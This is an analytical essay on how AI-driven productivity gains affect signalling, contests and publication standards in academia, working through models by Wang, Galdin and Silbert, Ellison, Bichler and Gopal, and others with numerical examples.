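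In markets of any size with equal numbers on both sides, whether sorting by signals does better than a lottery depends on how the failure rate changes with ability. The failure rate is the density of people at a given ability divided by the share of people above it. If it falls as ability rises, the gaps between people tend to widen towards the top, and sorting does better. If it rises, the lottery does better. For distributions that fit neither description, the answer can depend on the size of the market. In one example, sorting is better with up to nine pairs and the lottery is better with ten or more.

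Every applicant, including the most able, would do better in a lottery than by signalling if ability has an upper limit and high ability is more common than it would be under an even spread. Some academic selections may well meet these conditions. A committee choosing among twenty shortlisted applicants probably sees a narrow range of ability, while a first pass through a thousand applications covers a much wider one. The same effort spent on signalling could therefore be worthwhile in the first pass but wasted at the shortlist stage.

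A uniform productivity gain changes none of these results, because Hoppe and colleagues measure signals by what people spend on them, and that spending is the same for any cost function that everyone shares.

### Effort laundering

A signal may also stop reflecting effort and ability, in which case raising the bar does not help. Wang models research assistants who work for a professor for a couple of years in the hope of a recommendation letter that gets them into a PhD programme. The professor sees only their work, not their ability or how hard they think. Some of the work is routine, such as cleaning data, debugging code and running standard regressions, and the rest is novel, such as proposing hypotheses or interpreting ambiguous results. AI lets an assistant hand in excellent routine work with very little thought, which Wang calls effort laundering.

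Wang's Proposition 4 compares the chance that an able, hard-working assistant produces excellent routine work with the chance that a less able, idle one does. As AI improves at routine tasks, the ratio of these chances approaches one. Suppose 40 per cent of assistants are able, and before AI the chances are 80 and 20 per cent. A professor who sees excellent work can then be 73 per cent sure that the assistant is able. If AI raises the chances to 95 and 90 per cent, that figure drops to 41 per cent, close to the 40 per cent the professor would have assumed without seeing the work.

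To keep admissions committees' trust in their letters, professors must then ignore routine work and judge assistants only by their novel work. A good letter comes to indicate creativity instead of technical skill. Wang suspects that this would favour students from elite universities, because teaching oneself to program is easier than learning to ask original questions. As a test, Wang proposes checking whether professors increasingly praise new hypotheses in their letters and less often praise good coding.

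In Wang's model, a letter is either good or bad, so none can be better than good. If 150 assistants have good letters and there are 100 places, each has a two in three chance of getting one. If AI raises the number with good letters to 200, the chance falls to one in two. This is why higher productivity need not make assistants better off in the model.

The proposal to judge novel work instead assumes that AI cannot do that work alone. This is true of fewer and fewer tasks, and the argument about routine work applies to each task that AI takes over. A professor would eventually have to rely on watching the assistant work or asking for an explanation in person.

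### Cover letters on a freelance platform

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies what happened to one signal, the written job proposal, when AI made it almost effortless to produce. On Freelancer.com, employers post small jobs and workers from around the world apply with a price and a short proposal, much like a cover letter. The data cover about 61,000 programming jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024, and the 2.7 million applications they attracted. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and in April 2023 the site added its own tool that writes a proposal at the click of a button. Employers cannot see who used it.

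They had a language model score each proposal from 0 to 18, mostly on how closely it addressed the particular job. To catch recycled letters, they gave a proposal no credit for tailoring if it was almost identical to another by the same worker. The site's click records also showed how long each worker spent reading the job post and writing the application.

Before ChatGPT, the proposals largely fit Spence's theory. Proposals that took longer to write scored higher, even among proposals by the same person. A score one standard deviation higher raised the chance of getting the job by as much as cutting the price by about $26. Time spent on the proposal also predicted whether hired workers would finish the job with a five-star rating. Employers could not observe effort directly, but tailored writing gave them some evidence of it.

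By the spring of 2024, the link had largely disappeared. Proposals written with the site's tool scored 11.9 points on average, against 5.2 for proposals before ChatGPT. Among the proposals written with the tool, those that took longer scored lower. The value of a higher score to employers had fallen from $26 to $15. The score no longer predicted whether the worker would do the job well. Time spent on the proposal still did, but employers couldn't see it.

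The proposals' scores varied more once AI was used, with the standard deviation rising from 3.0 to 4.6. Employers could still tell a tailored proposal from a generic one, but they could no longer learn much about the applicant from the difference, because AI let people submit tailored proposals without the effort of writing them.

This is a before-and-after comparison, and other things changed in the meantime. For example, the share of applications from people who had never won a job on the site rose from 13 to 21 per cent. Still, the timing supports the explanation, because employers' response to the score began to weaken soon after ChatGPT appeared and weakened further once the site had its own tool.

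Galdin and Silbert estimated a version of Spence's model on data from before ChatGPT. They then simulated the same market with no written signal, so that employers chose by price and a few visible facts such as reputation and country. In the simulation, workers in the top fifth of ability were hired 19 per cent less often and those in the bottom fifth 14 per cent more often. The simulation describes an extreme case, since employers in 2024 still gave the proposals some weight.

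Able workers lose so much partly because the facts employers can see account for only about 3 per cent of the differences in ability, which leaves employers little else to judge by. Able workers also tend to need higher pay, which puts them at a disadvantage once employers give more weight to price. Among the ablest fifth, those with the highest costs lose most, with a fall of 24 per cent.

Average wages fall by 5 per cent in the simulation. Workers as a group end up 4 per cent worse off, even though they no longer spend any time on proposals. Employers gain slightly, because lower wages more than make up for weaker recruits, and the total surplus falls by 1 per cent. Workers had little writing time to save, because the average proposal took about a minute and a half. The 29 or so applicants for a typical job together spent less than three-quarters of an hour. Yet their proposals gave employers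 a fairly good guide to ability, with a correlation of 0.55 between score and estimated ability.

### From freelance jobs to academic places

Academic signals take far more than a minute and a half to produce. A doctoral student may spend a year or more on the paper meant to impress employers. If that signal stopped working and people stopped producing it, they would save a lot of time, so the small overall loss on Freelancer.com is a poor guide to whether society would lose in academia. But a wrong choice would also do more harm, because a freelance job is over in hours or days and a PhD lasts for years.

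The figures of 19 and 14 per cent do not carry over to PhD admissions either. They partly reflect competition on price, and PhD applicants generally cannot offer to work for a lower stipend. Without a useful signal, an admissions committee would choose more or less at random, or rely more on what it can still see.

Committees can usually see more than an employer on Freelancer.com can. They have grades, references and sometimes interviews, so they lose less when personal statements become a weaker signal. Polished writing may no longer predict publication, but referees can still judge a paper's substance by checking a proof or asking for the data. The freelance result therefore applies better to the mainly persuasive parts of an application, such as cover letters and statements of motivation, than to research itself.

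Some academic writing serves to inform. Galdin and Silbert point out that AI may improve a market when people use it to explain what kind of job they want, not just to show that they deserve any job. An applicant who uses AI to describe a research interest more clearly may find a more suitable supervisor. But the harder it is to get a place anywhere, the more tempting it is to claim a perfect fit with every department.

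Spence intended his theory for people who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation. This describes PhD applicants and first-time authors much better than established professors, whom editors can judge by their earlier work. When writing stops working as a signal, newcomers lose one of their few ways to stand out. If committees then give more weight to the name of an applicant's university, an able student from a little-known one cannot quickly make up for the disadvantage.

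## When do journals and admissions committees raise the bar, and by how much?

When a tool makes papers and applications easier to produce, journals and admissions committees can accept more of them or ask more of each. Researchers and applicants keep some of the time they save only if these demands grow more slowly than productivity.

### Fixed places or a fixed standard

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on what the gatekeeper holds fixed. A journal has 1,000 potential authors, whose ability θ is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Each values a place in the journal at 100 units of effort. Writing a paper of quality x takes x/(Aθ) units, where A is the productivity that all authors share, so an author of ability 0.5 needs twice as much effort as one of ability 1 to write a paper of the same quality. Authors know their own ability and the bar. They write a paper that just reaches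 the bar if it takes no more than 100 units of effort, and otherwise write nothing.

Suppose A is 1 and the journal has 100 places. These go to the authors with ability above 0.9, so the bar is 90, the level at which an author of ability 0.9 spends 100, the full value of a place, and breaks even. The ablest author spends 90 and keeps 10. The successful authors spend about 9,480 in total on places worth 10,000, or 95 per cent of their value. With 500 places the bar would be 50, and spending would take 69 per cent. Authors keep less at a selective journal because the least able successful author, whose break-even point sets the bar, is almost as able as the best.

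Now suppose a tool doubles A. If the bar stayed at 90, anyone with ability above 0.45 would write a paper, and the journal would receive 550 papers for 100 places. The bar has to rise to 180 for only 100 authors to find writing a paper worthwhile. A paper of that quality takes 180/(2θ) in effort, which equals the old 90/θ, so each author works as hard as before. The editor can bring this about without deciding to be stricter, just by accepting the best 100 papers.

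A gatekeeper with a fixed standard accepts everyone who meets it, as thesis examiners roughly do. If the standard stays at 90, 55 per cent of authors meet it, and the effort required of the most able author falls from 90 to 45.

The bar can rise even when places are unlimited. Employers who used a signal to identify able researchers had room for everyone, but they still had to double the signal they required when productivity doubled. A gatekeeper who wants to tell people apart may therefore raise the bar as much as one with limited places.

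Some gatekeepers keep numbers down more crudely, by rejecting a larger share of submissions outright. *Tenure Under Pressure* (2025) simulates a publishing system in which 10 per cent of academics use AI to write 20 papers a year instead of two. Submissions roughly double, and editors send 15 per cent of papers to referees instead of 30 per cent. Referees therefore receive about as many papers as before, and the AI users' gains reduce everyone else's chances. An academic who still writes two papers a year gets an average of 0.3 papers past the editor instead of 0.6, while one who writes 20 gets three.

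### The elasticity of the bar

Most real gatekeepers are somewhere between these extremes. Suppose the bar grows in proportion to A^η. The exponent η is the elasticity of the bar, roughly the percentage by which it rises when productivity rises by one per cent. In the example, the cost of clearing the bar becomes

cost = 90·A^η / (Aθ) = (90/θ)·A^(η−1)

If η is below 1, the cost falls as productivity rises, and authors keep part of the gain. If η is 1, the cost does not change and the gain disappears. The table shows the effect of doubling productivity if a place is still worth 100.

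| | Bar | Authors accepted | Ablest author's cost | Share of prizes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 90 | 100 | 90 | 95% |
| η = 0 (fixed standard) | 90 | 550 | 45 | 65% |
| η = 0.5 | 127 | 364 | 64 | 79% |
| η = 1 (fixed places) | 180 | 100 | 90 | 95% |

Adding places helps authors only modestly. If the journal doubled its places to 200, the bar would still rise to 160, and the most able author's cost would fall only from 90 to 80. This corresponds to an η of 0.83.

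If η were above 1, successful authors would have to put in more effort than before. That could not last if nothing else changed. At an η of 1.1, the bar would be 193 and only 35 authors would write a paper for the 100 places, so the journal would have to lower the bar.

But a new tool may also attract more contestants. If 1,000 new authors with the same range of ability join in, the places go to those with ability above 0.95, the bar rises to 190 and the most able author's effort is 95. Authors between 0.9 and 0.95, who used to get in, give up. *Job Market Signaling of Relative Position, or Becker Married to Spence* (Hopkins, 2012) finds a similar pattern when candidates compete for jobs of differing quality. If pay is rigid, as it is for new lecturers in most European countries, stronger competition makes able candidates signal more and discourages the less able, who signal less. If pay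 can adjust freely, everyone signals less, because wages fall.

Going without a place may also become worse. Suppose departments stop hiring people who have no paper in the journal, which leaves each of those people 20 worse off. Authors will then put in up to 120 worth of effort to get a paper in, and the bar rises to 216, an η of about 1.26. The ablest author now puts in 108 worth of effort for a place worth 100, and ends up 8 worse off instead of 10 better off, but would be 20 worse off without the paper.

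Luck can have the same effect. In the two-worker tournament, where luck is added to output, a 50 per cent rise in productivity raised output from 5 to 11.25. Output therefore grew with the square of productivity, an elasticity of 2.

### What a place is worth if the bar stays put

The table assumes that a place is still worth 100 when 550 authors have one. This is unlikely, because a place is valuable partly as evidence about the paper and its author. In *Certification under Cheap Generation*, Bichler and Gopal (2026) model the value of a journal's endorsement as the value of a fully credible endorsement multiplied by the share of endorsed papers that are genuine contributions.

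Suppose that, in the example, a place is worth 100 times the share of accepted authors who would also have got in before the tool arrived. If the bar stays at 90, the value of a place falls to 55. At that value, 182 authors submit, and the 100 who would have got in before make up 55 per cent of them. The ablest author now spends effort worth 45 on a place worth 55 and gains 10, as before. Less able authors benefit. Someone of ability 0.9, who used to break even, gains 5, and authors between 0.82 and 0.9 get in for the first time. Together, authors gain about 970, compared with 520 before the tool. They would have gained about 19,000 if a place had still been worth 100.

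The value of a place in a journal can also collapse. In Bichler and Gopal's model, journals endorse some flawed or trivial papers by mistake. If researchers with genuine work submit less often, these papers make up a larger share of what the journal endorses, so its endorsement is worth less and even fewer of those researchers submit. Once there are too many weak submissions, the outcome in which they keep submitting genuine work abruptly disappears. Even an online journal with unlimited space therefore has a reason to raise its bar when weak papers multiply.

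### Editors who choose the bar deliberately

So far the bar has followed from the number of places or from what readers infer. An editor might also set it with its effect on authors in mind. *Publication Design with Incentives in Mind* (Jagadeesan and Viviano, 2025) considers an ideal editor who wants to draw readers' limited attention to the results that matter most to them. A researcher does a study only if the chance of publication justifies the cost, so if research is expensive, the editor has to publish some unimportant results to get any research done.

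Suppose publication is worth 100 to the researcher, and the editor wants to publish only results at least one standard deviation away from what readers expect. About 32 per cent of results are that surprising. If a study costs 50, nobody will do it for a 32 per cent chance of publication, so the editor lowers the bar to 0.67 standard deviations, which raises the chance to 50 per cent. If a tool cuts the cost to 25, the editor can go back to one standard deviation. If the cost halves again, to 12.5, the editor has no reason to move the bar, since a 32 per cent chance is more than enough to make the study worthwhile. The researcher's expected gain goes from 0 to 7 and then to 19.

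In Jagadeesan and Viviano's model, a cheaper way of doing research raises the bar only up to a point, and after that the researcher keeps the savings. The model has only one researcher, so it leaves out competition from other submissions for readers' attention. They also find that the bar that guarantees publication should be higher if researchers can manipulate their results. The editor should then publish results just below that bar only some of the time, so that researchers gain nothing by exaggerating them.

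In *Buying the Right to Monitor*, Hakobyan (2026) models authors who spend effort polishing their papers, which leaves the overall acceptance rate unchanged. A journal that accepts fewer papers has fewer of them close to the cut-off, so polish makes less difference and authors do less of it. If the stakes are high enough, authors gain more from this saving than they lose from their lower chances of acceptance, and the editor can tighten standards without harming them.

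The advice changes once AI can write plausible referee reports. In Hakobyan's main example, only one reviewer in eight then does any real reading. Polish influences few of the reports, so raising the bar saves authors little effort. The editor should start detecting AI-written reports. Detection makes polish matter again, so the editor should also accept more papers to compensate.

This reversal depends on Hakobyan's condition that the editor's reforms must not leave authors worse off. In the model, accepting fewer papers always raises the average quality of those accepted, as long as some reviewers read them, so an editor free to leave authors worse off would have no reason to accept more. Real editors face pressure to meet this condition only if authors can take their papers to another journal of similar standing.

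### Standards that drift by themselves

A bar can also rise when productivity does not. Economics papers had grown much longer, and revisions much more extensive, by the time Ellison (2002), in *Evolving Standards for Academic Publishing*, offered an explanation. A paper in this theory has two kinds of quality. The importance of its main ideas is q. Everything that referees can ask an author to improve is r, which includes robustness checks, extensions, exposition and the discussion of earlier work. The letter r therefore covers more than polish, since a robustness check can change what a paper establishes. Referees think a paper good enough if

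α·q + (1 − α)·r ≥ z

where α is the weight that the profession gives to ideas and z is the bar. Authors first divide their time between ideas and revisions. Referees then look at q and tell each author how much r the paper needs. After the revisions, the editor moves the bar up or down as far as necessary to fill the journal.

Any weight α can persist if everyone expects it. If everyone believes that revisions matter most, referees ask for them, authors make them and editors accept the papers that have them. The choice of weight affects authors with strong ideas the most. Suppose the bar is 0.5 and the two kinds of quality count equally. A paper with an idea worth 0.7 then needs an r of 0.3, and one with an idea worth 0.4 needs 0.6. If ideas count for only 30 per cent, the r needed rises to 0.41 for the better idea and falls to 0.54 for the weaker one.

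Better technology could raise r. If a tool lets authors produce more r per hour, Ellison's model predicts that they will put more effort into r and that published papers will contain more of it. This prediction depends partly on the assumption that authors care about free time only when it does not affect their chance of publication, so authors in the model are unlikely to use the tool to work less.

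Ellison focuses mainly on an explanation that needs no new technology. Referees learn the profession's standards from the reports they get on their own papers and from what editors do with papers they have refereed. If referees ask for slightly too much, the editor cannot fill the journal without accepting some papers that fall short. These are mostly papers with weaker ideas whose authors have revised as much as they could, since authors with strong ideas revise only as much as they need to. Referees who see these papers accepted conclude that the bar is lower than they thought and that revisions count for more.

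Standards would soon settle again if this happened only once, but they keep shifting if academics slightly overrate their own papers. Academics who do so think the standard they were held to was higher than it really was, and they apply that higher standard when they referee. Referees therefore always ask for a little too much, and each round of surprising acceptances shifts the weight a little further from ideas towards revisions. In Ellison's simulation, the weight on ideas falls from 0.8 to 0.4 in about 200 rounds. The drift stops at about 0.34, when no idea is good enough to guarantee publication. Referees who ask for extra revisions to impress the editor would have the same effect, even without overconfidence.

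The evidence for this theory is mostly indirect. In the companion study, *The Slowdown of the Economics Publishing Process* (2000), Ellison found it difficult to attribute much of the slowdown to observable changes in the profession. This is consistent with changing norms but does not show that they caused the slowdown. A more direct test would be whether referees become more demanding after receiving demanding reports themselves.

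This kind of drift makes η hard to measure. Suppose productivity and the bar both double over some period, but the bar would have risen by 20 per cent without the tool. η would appear to be 1, but the tool's effect on the bar would imply an η of only 0.74. Authors would be better off with the tool than without it, even though they work as hard as they did at the start.

The effect of a higher bar also depends on which qualities it rewards. Building on Ellison's distinction, Bichler and Gopal compare a journal with an AI service that only checks papers for errors. The journal encourages more substantive work than the service only if the weight its reviewers give to presentation, relative to substance, is below a certain threshold. When presentation takes less effort, that threshold falls, provided competition for research resources stays the same. A journal whose reviewers have always slightly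 favoured good writing may therefore start to encourage less substantive work than the service would, even if the journal changes nothing. This is true whether it has a fixed standard or a fixed number of places, so raising the bar does not solve the problem if reviewers judge papers on the same mixture of qualities as before.

### Wang's Proposition 3

Wang applies the idea of a rising bar to research assistants who hope for a place on a PhD programme. Proposition 3 supposes that AI makes every pair of professor and assistant more productive, and draws four conclusions:

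1. Professors send more good recommendation letters.
2. A good letter gives its holder a smaller chance of admission.
3. To keep assistants willing to take the job, wages must fall or stay the same, or the work must become less costly to them. Assistants do not necessarily benefit.
4. Everyone is worse off than if professors could commit themselves not to escalate, and competition uses up at least part of the gain.

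These results come from a prisoner's dilemma. Each professor can use AI to make an assistant's work look more impressive, which improves the assistant's rank whatever other professors do. So they all do it, but the number of PhD places stays the same.

The first two conclusions depend on how much professors raise their own bar for a good letter. If they raise it in line with productivity, neither the number of good letters nor the value of each changes. The number increases only if they raise the bar by less than that (η < 1). In the proof, Wang attributes the increase in good letters to a higher standard, although a higher standard would by itself reduce their number.

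When good letters become more common, each letter-holder has a smaller chance of a place, but assistants as a group do not. In the earlier example with 100 places, a letter-holder's chance fell from two in three to one in two. But if 300 assistants compete for those places, one who does not yet know how the letter will turn out has a one in three chance in both cases. That chance falls only if there are more assistants or fewer places.

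The third conclusion seems to get the direction of the wage wrong. In Wang's model, a professor has to offer the marginal assistant, the one who is only just willing to take the job, enough to match what the assistant could get elsewhere, which Wang sets at zero:

wage − cost of effort + chance of a place × value of a place = 0

Suppose effort costs 80 and a PhD place is worth 90. With a two-in-three chance of a place, the prospect is worth 60, so the wage must be 20. If the chance falls to one half, the prospect is worth 45 and the wage must rise to 35. Wang writes that the wage minus the cost of effort must fall to compensate, but under the equation it must rise. The wage itself can fall only if AI reduces the cost of effort by more than the 15 lost from the prospect. For example, if the cost of effort dropped from 80 to 60, a wage of 15 would be enough.

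In all these cases, the marginal assistant ends up exactly as well off as in another job, and so cannot lose from the arms race or gain from an agreement to end it. Wang nevertheless concludes that such an agreement would make assistants strictly better off. This could be true of more able assistants, who find the work easier and may be better off than they would be in another job. Otherwise, the cost of the arms race falls on professors, who have to pay assistants more.

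The fourth conclusion compares the arms race with an agreement not to escalate, so we can learn little from it about whether people are worse off than before AI. Suppose AI would save a professor and an assistant 20 weeks if they produced the same work as before, and escalation uses up 12 of them. They are 12 weeks worse off than under the agreement but 8 weeks better off than before AI. This fits Wang's statement that competition uses up at least part of the gain. Yet in Wang's summary of the effects, AI lowers the combined welfare of professors and assistants, which in this example would require escalation to use up more than 20 weeks. In terms of the bar, η would have to be above 1, and nothing in the proof explains why it should be.

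The proof is also inconsistent about the cost of escalating. Wang leaves it out when showing that every professor escalates, but counts it when showing that they all lose by doing so. A professor would not escalate if the cost exceeded the value of a better rank. Wang's argument that they all lose also leaves out the additional papers, which benefit professors directly in the model.

The simpler point still holds that making every assistant more productive does not create any PhD places. Wang proposes to test the proposition by checking whether the share of assistants who enter the top ten programmes stays flat while successful applicants have more co-authored papers than before. But fixed places would keep that share flat in any case, and the number of papers would rise at any η above zero. Finding out whether assistants are worse off would also require knowing whether they now work longer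 hours.

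## When does society gain or lose from the extra output?

Contestants who gain nothing from a better tool may still produce more with it, and other people may find the extra output useful. In the raffle with ten contestants and a prize of 100, total spending is always 90, so total output is 90 divided by c, the cost of a unit. Suppose each unit is worth b to people outside the contest, such as a paper's readers. Leaving out the cost of evaluation,

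welfare = prize − spending + b × output = 10 + 90b/c

| Value of a unit to others (b) | Welfare if a unit costs 1 | Welfare if a unit costs 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 100 |
| −0.05 | 5.5 | 1 |

The contestants together keep 10 in all six cases. If b is 0.5, halving the cost of a unit raises welfare by 45, and all of that gain goes to people outside the contest. If the output is useless, nobody gains. If the output does slight harm, for example because false findings mislead readers, halving the cost doubles the harm.

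A lottery for the same prize would cost nothing and produce nothing, so welfare would be 100. A contest beats the lottery when a unit of output is worth more to others than it costs to make. If that value, b, is 0.5, the contest does worse than the lottery at a unit cost of 1, equally well at 0.5, and much better at 0.25, where welfare is 190. Better tools can therefore make a wasteful contest worthwhile, even though the contestants themselves are no better off.

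Each additional unit is probably worth less as output grows, since papers overlap and readers have limited time. If the total value to others rises with the square root of output, and the first 90 units are again worth 45, 180 units are worth about 64. Halving the cost then raises welfare from 55 to 74 instead of 100.

Society can also gain when the contestants lose. In the tournament between two workers, a 50 per cent rise in productivity left each worker 15.6 worse off and raised each one's output by 6.25 units. Society gains overall if each extra unit is worth more than 2.5 to others.

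The same reasoning applies to signals. When productivity doubled and the signal had no ceiling, able researchers sent 80 units instead of 40 for the same effort. The extra 40 units are a gain to society if they are pages that readers can use, but worth nothing if they are exercises that only a hiring committee looks at.

### Creating value and taking it

So far, a better tool has changed how much people produce but not what kind of work they do. Glode and Ordoñez (2025), in *Technological Progress and Rent Seeking*, study two rival firms that can each divide a fixed stock of resources between creating value and taking value from the other. Firm i puts s_i into creating and x_i into taking. If π is the value a firm creates and α the share it takes of its rival's,

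payoff of i = π(s_i) × [1 − α(x_j)] + π(s_j) × α(x_i)

The first part is what the firm keeps of its own output. The second is what it takes from its rival, and taking it creates no new output.

Technology enters as two multipliers, with π(s) = P·y(s) and α(x) = Q·a(x). P is the productivity of creating, and Q is the productivity of taking. Both firms share them, so the gains are uniform. A firm has found its best split when one more unit of resources would earn the same in either use:

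P·y′(s_i) × [1 − Q·a(x_j)] = P·y(s_j) × Q·a′(x_i)

P appears on both sides and cancels out. If creating becomes twice as productive, an extra unit spent on it earns a firm twice as much. An extra unit spent on taking also earns twice as much, because the rival's output has doubled. Firms therefore keep the same split between creating and taking, and output doubles.

Q does not cancel out, because when taking becomes more productive, each firm keeps less of what it creates and can take more of what its rival creates. Both changes favour taking, so if a general-purpose technology improves both activities, resources move towards taking, even if creating improves much more.

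Glode and Ordoñez illustrate this with y(s) = s/(1 + s), a(x) = x/(1 + x) and 25 units of resources per firm. Solving their equation with both technologies at the same level gives:

| Level of both technologies | Share of resources spent on taking | Output per firm | Output if nobody could take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 48% | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| 0.75 | 61% | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 0.98 | 80% | 0.82 | 0.94 |
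| 1.00 | 83% | 0.81 | 0.96 |

In Glode and Ordoñez's model, output rises until the technology reaches about 0.97 and then falls by just over 1 per cent, although they describe it as falling throughout the range from 0.75 to 1. When output starts to fall, each firm is already taking more than nine-tenths of what the other creates, so progress makes everyone poorer only in an extreme case.

The drag on progress is a more robust result. When both technologies improve by a third, from 0.75 to 1, output rises by only 19 per cent, to 0.81. Output would rise by the full third, to 0.91, if only the technology for creating improved, and would fall to 0.61 if only the technology for taking improved.

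They also derive a general condition. Resources move towards taking if

(growth in what taking is worth to the firm) + (growth in what an extra unit of resources can take) > (growth in what creating is worth to the firm) + (growth in what an extra unit of resources can create)

All four terms are proportional changes caused by the new technology. In the basic model with equal progress, an extra unit of resources becomes more effective at the same rate in both uses, so those two terms balance. But taking becomes more valuable because there is more to take, and creating becomes less valuable because the firm keeps a smaller share of what it creates. Glode and Ordoñez argue that the condition also holds for lawsuits, because a richer defendant can pay more, and for lobbying over tax revenue that grows with output. Their main application is high-frequency trading, where firms can use fast systems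 to serve clients or to trade ahead of them.

The condition can fail if the amount at stake does not grow with what rivals create. A place in a journal is arguably like this, since it does not become more valuable to its holder when other people's papers improve. Suppose ten researchers compete in the raffle for 100, and each has 20 hours. An hour of other, useful work earns 1, which a researcher gives up by spending that hour on the contest. Each spends 9 hours competing and 11 on useful work. A tool then doubles productivity in both activities. An hour of useful work now earns 2, but the prize is still 100. Each researcher cuts contest hours to 4.5 and still produces as many tickets as before. Useful hours rise from 11 to 15.5, and useful output from 11 to 31. The uniform gain therefore moves effort out of the contest, and each researcher's total payoff rises from 21 to 41.

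This good result depends on useful work rewarding its author directly. Consulting does this, as does research that an employer rewards for its own sake. But most academic research rewards its author largely through the contest, with publications and grants. Academic credit may also fit the basic model of Glode and Ordoñez better than a journal place does. If AI helps researchers find more new ideas, it also gives others more to exploit, for instance by writing up the obvious extensions before the originator does.

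### Substance and polish

A single paper can contain both useful work and work done only to win. Bichler and Gopal model authors who choose an amount of substance, x, and an amount of polish, y. For an author of average ability,

payoff = A·x + B·y − ½(χx² + 2ρxy + κy²)

A and B are the career rewards for a unit of substance and a unit of polish, and χ and κ govern how costly each is to produce. The term with ρ is the time for which the two compete: the more polishing an author does, the more costly each unit of substance becomes. The best choice of substance is

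x = (κA − ρB) / (χκ − ρ²)

so a higher reward for polish reduces substance whenever ρ is above zero.

Making polish easier to produce can reverse Bichler and Gopal's comparison between a journal and an AI service that only checks papers for errors. In this example with invented numbers, χ is 1 and ρ is 0.5. Authors who use only the checking service earn 4 for a unit of substance and 3 for a unit of polish, because readers respond to both. The journal does the same checks, and its reviewers add 1 to the reward for substance and 1.5 to the reward for polish. Polish then becomes easier to produce, and κ falls from 1 to 0.5.

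| Substance per author | κ = 1 | κ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Checking service only | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| Journal whose reviewers reward polish | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| Journal whose reviewers ignore polish | 4.7 | 4.0 |

Before the change, the journal encouraged more substance than the service did. Afterwards it encourages only half as much. The journal does better than the service only if its reviewers' reward for polish, divided by their reward for substance, is below κ/ρ. That ratio is 1.5 throughout, but the threshold falls from 2 to 1. When polish was hard to produce, the extra reward led authors to do only a little more of it. Once it is easy, they do a lot more, which takes time from their research.

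Reviewers seem to respond to presentation. Bichler and Gopal cite an experiment in which economists rated working papers higher after a language edit. The result does not prove bias, because clearer writing also makes a contribution easier to judge.

AI may also reduce the time that polishing takes away from research. If ρ falls to zero, the journal's authors produce 5 units of substance whatever the value of κ, compared with 3.7 before the tool. If ρ falls but stays above zero, the effect on substance depends on how much κ falls too. If κ halves in the example, substance at the journal still rises as long as ρ drops from 0.5 to below about 0.17. A tool that polishes a draft at the press of a button therefore probably helps research, but one that lets an author spend days trying out better versions of the same introduction may not.

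AI also makes substance easier to produce, through coding, calculation and data work. In the example, reducing χ from 1 to 0.75 while κ stays at 1 raises substance at the journal from 3.7 to 5.5. If χ and κ both fall, to 0.75 and 0.5, substance drops to 2.0, so making research easier does not always offset the effect of making polish easier. Bichler and Gopal assume that choosing a question and interpreting the answer take as much effort as before. If AI reduces that effort too, χ can fall further and authors will produce more substance.

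They measure society's gain as substance minus a penalty for polish beyond what helps readers understand the work. Under this measure, making polish easier does some harm even when it takes no time, because authors produce more of it. But the penalty is an assumption, and for readers who struggle with badly written papers, the extra polish could reasonably count as a benefit.

### Why reviewers may keep rewarding polish

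Bichler and Gopal show that reviewers can still have reason to pay attention to polish once everyone has it. In their model, reviewers see substance imperfectly and use polish as a clue to it. Able authors produce more of both, so a polished paper is still more likely to be a good one. As polish gets easier to produce, authors differ more in how much of it they choose, and the weight reviewers should give it to best predict substance rises or stays the same. In one example, reducing κ from 2 to 0.3 raises this weight from 0.03 to 0.45 of the weight on substance.

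This creates a conflict between judging papers and encouraging good ones. A reviewer judges a finished paper best by using every clue, including polish. But if authors knew in advance that reviewers would ignore polish, they would spend more time on research. In the table above, ignoring polish adds 1 unit of substance per author when κ is 1 and 3 units when κ is 0.5. In Bichler and Gopal's example, the gain from ignoring it rises from 0.003 to 0.31. An editor might get reviewers to ignore polish by using a review form that asks about the contribution and the evidence before asking for a recommendation.

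Reviewers who ignore polish give up a useful clue and make more mistakes about which papers are best, unless they read carefully enough to judge the substance directly. The worst outcome, in which reviewers who weigh polish in this way make a journal less useful than the checking service, also seems to require unusual conditions. In Bichler and Gopal's example of it, polish takes 1/250 as much effort as substance. AI-written prose may well be that easy to produce, but then it probably takes little time from research.

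Polish can also stop being a useful clue to a paper's quality. If every author reaches the same maximum level of polish, it no longer helps distinguish good papers from bad ones, and reviewers should ignore it. If a journal receives many worthless papers that are more polished than the genuine ones, reviewers should count polish against a paper. The freelance market is closer to these cases than to the basic model, because well-tailored proposals there stopped predicting good work once AI could write them.

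### Creative and mechanical work

A tool can make mechanical work too attractive, as well as polish. In *Performance Manipulation*, AI speeds up mechanical work, such as running standard regressions, while ability matters only for creative work, such as forming hypotheses. The gatekeeper sees only total performance.

Suppose a researcher has 10 hours to divide between creative work (a hours) and mechanical work (m hours). Performance is 2θ√a + 2γ√m, where θ is the researcher's ability and γ is the strength of the tool. Performance is highest when a/m = (θ/γ)². Suppose also that an able researcher has θ = 3, a less able one has θ = 1, and γ rises from 1 to 3.

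| | Able, before | Able, after | Less able, before | Less able, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative hours | 9 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Creative output | 18 | 13.4 | 4.5 | 2 |
| Mechanical output | 2 | 13.4 | 4.5 | 18 |
| Performance | 20 | 26.8 | 8.9 | 20 |

Both researchers appear to do better, but their combined creative output falls by almost a third. The able researcher's performance goes from more than double the other's to about a third higher, so a gatekeeper who sees performance with some noise will find it harder to tell them apart.

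Together, the two researchers produce about 7 fewer units of creative output and 25 more of mechanical output, so society gains only if a mechanical unit is worth more than about 0.28 of a creative one. Well-chosen robustness checks might be worth that much, but an additional literature survey that nobody reads is worth nothing.

In the example, both researchers always do some creative work. In *Performance Manipulation*, by contrast, everyone does only mechanical work once AI capability passes a certain level, and performance then reveals nothing about ability. At intermediate levels, only the less able do purely mechanical work, and their performance doesn't distinguish them from one another.

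The same theory compares contestants with people who work alone and are rewarded only for their own performance. Competition leads the least able to add only mechanical work, while people in the middle of the ability range add both mechanical and creative work. Competition therefore doesn't reduce anyone's creative work, because contestants can work longer hours. The stronger tool does draw people away from creative work, even when they work alone. A researcher with fixed hours can less easily add mechanical work without giving up creative work.

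The recommended remedy is to give more of the reward to the top places. This raises everyone's performance, and fewer people respond with mechanical work alone. But contestants also put in more effort, and the theory does not address whether the additional creative work is worth that effort.

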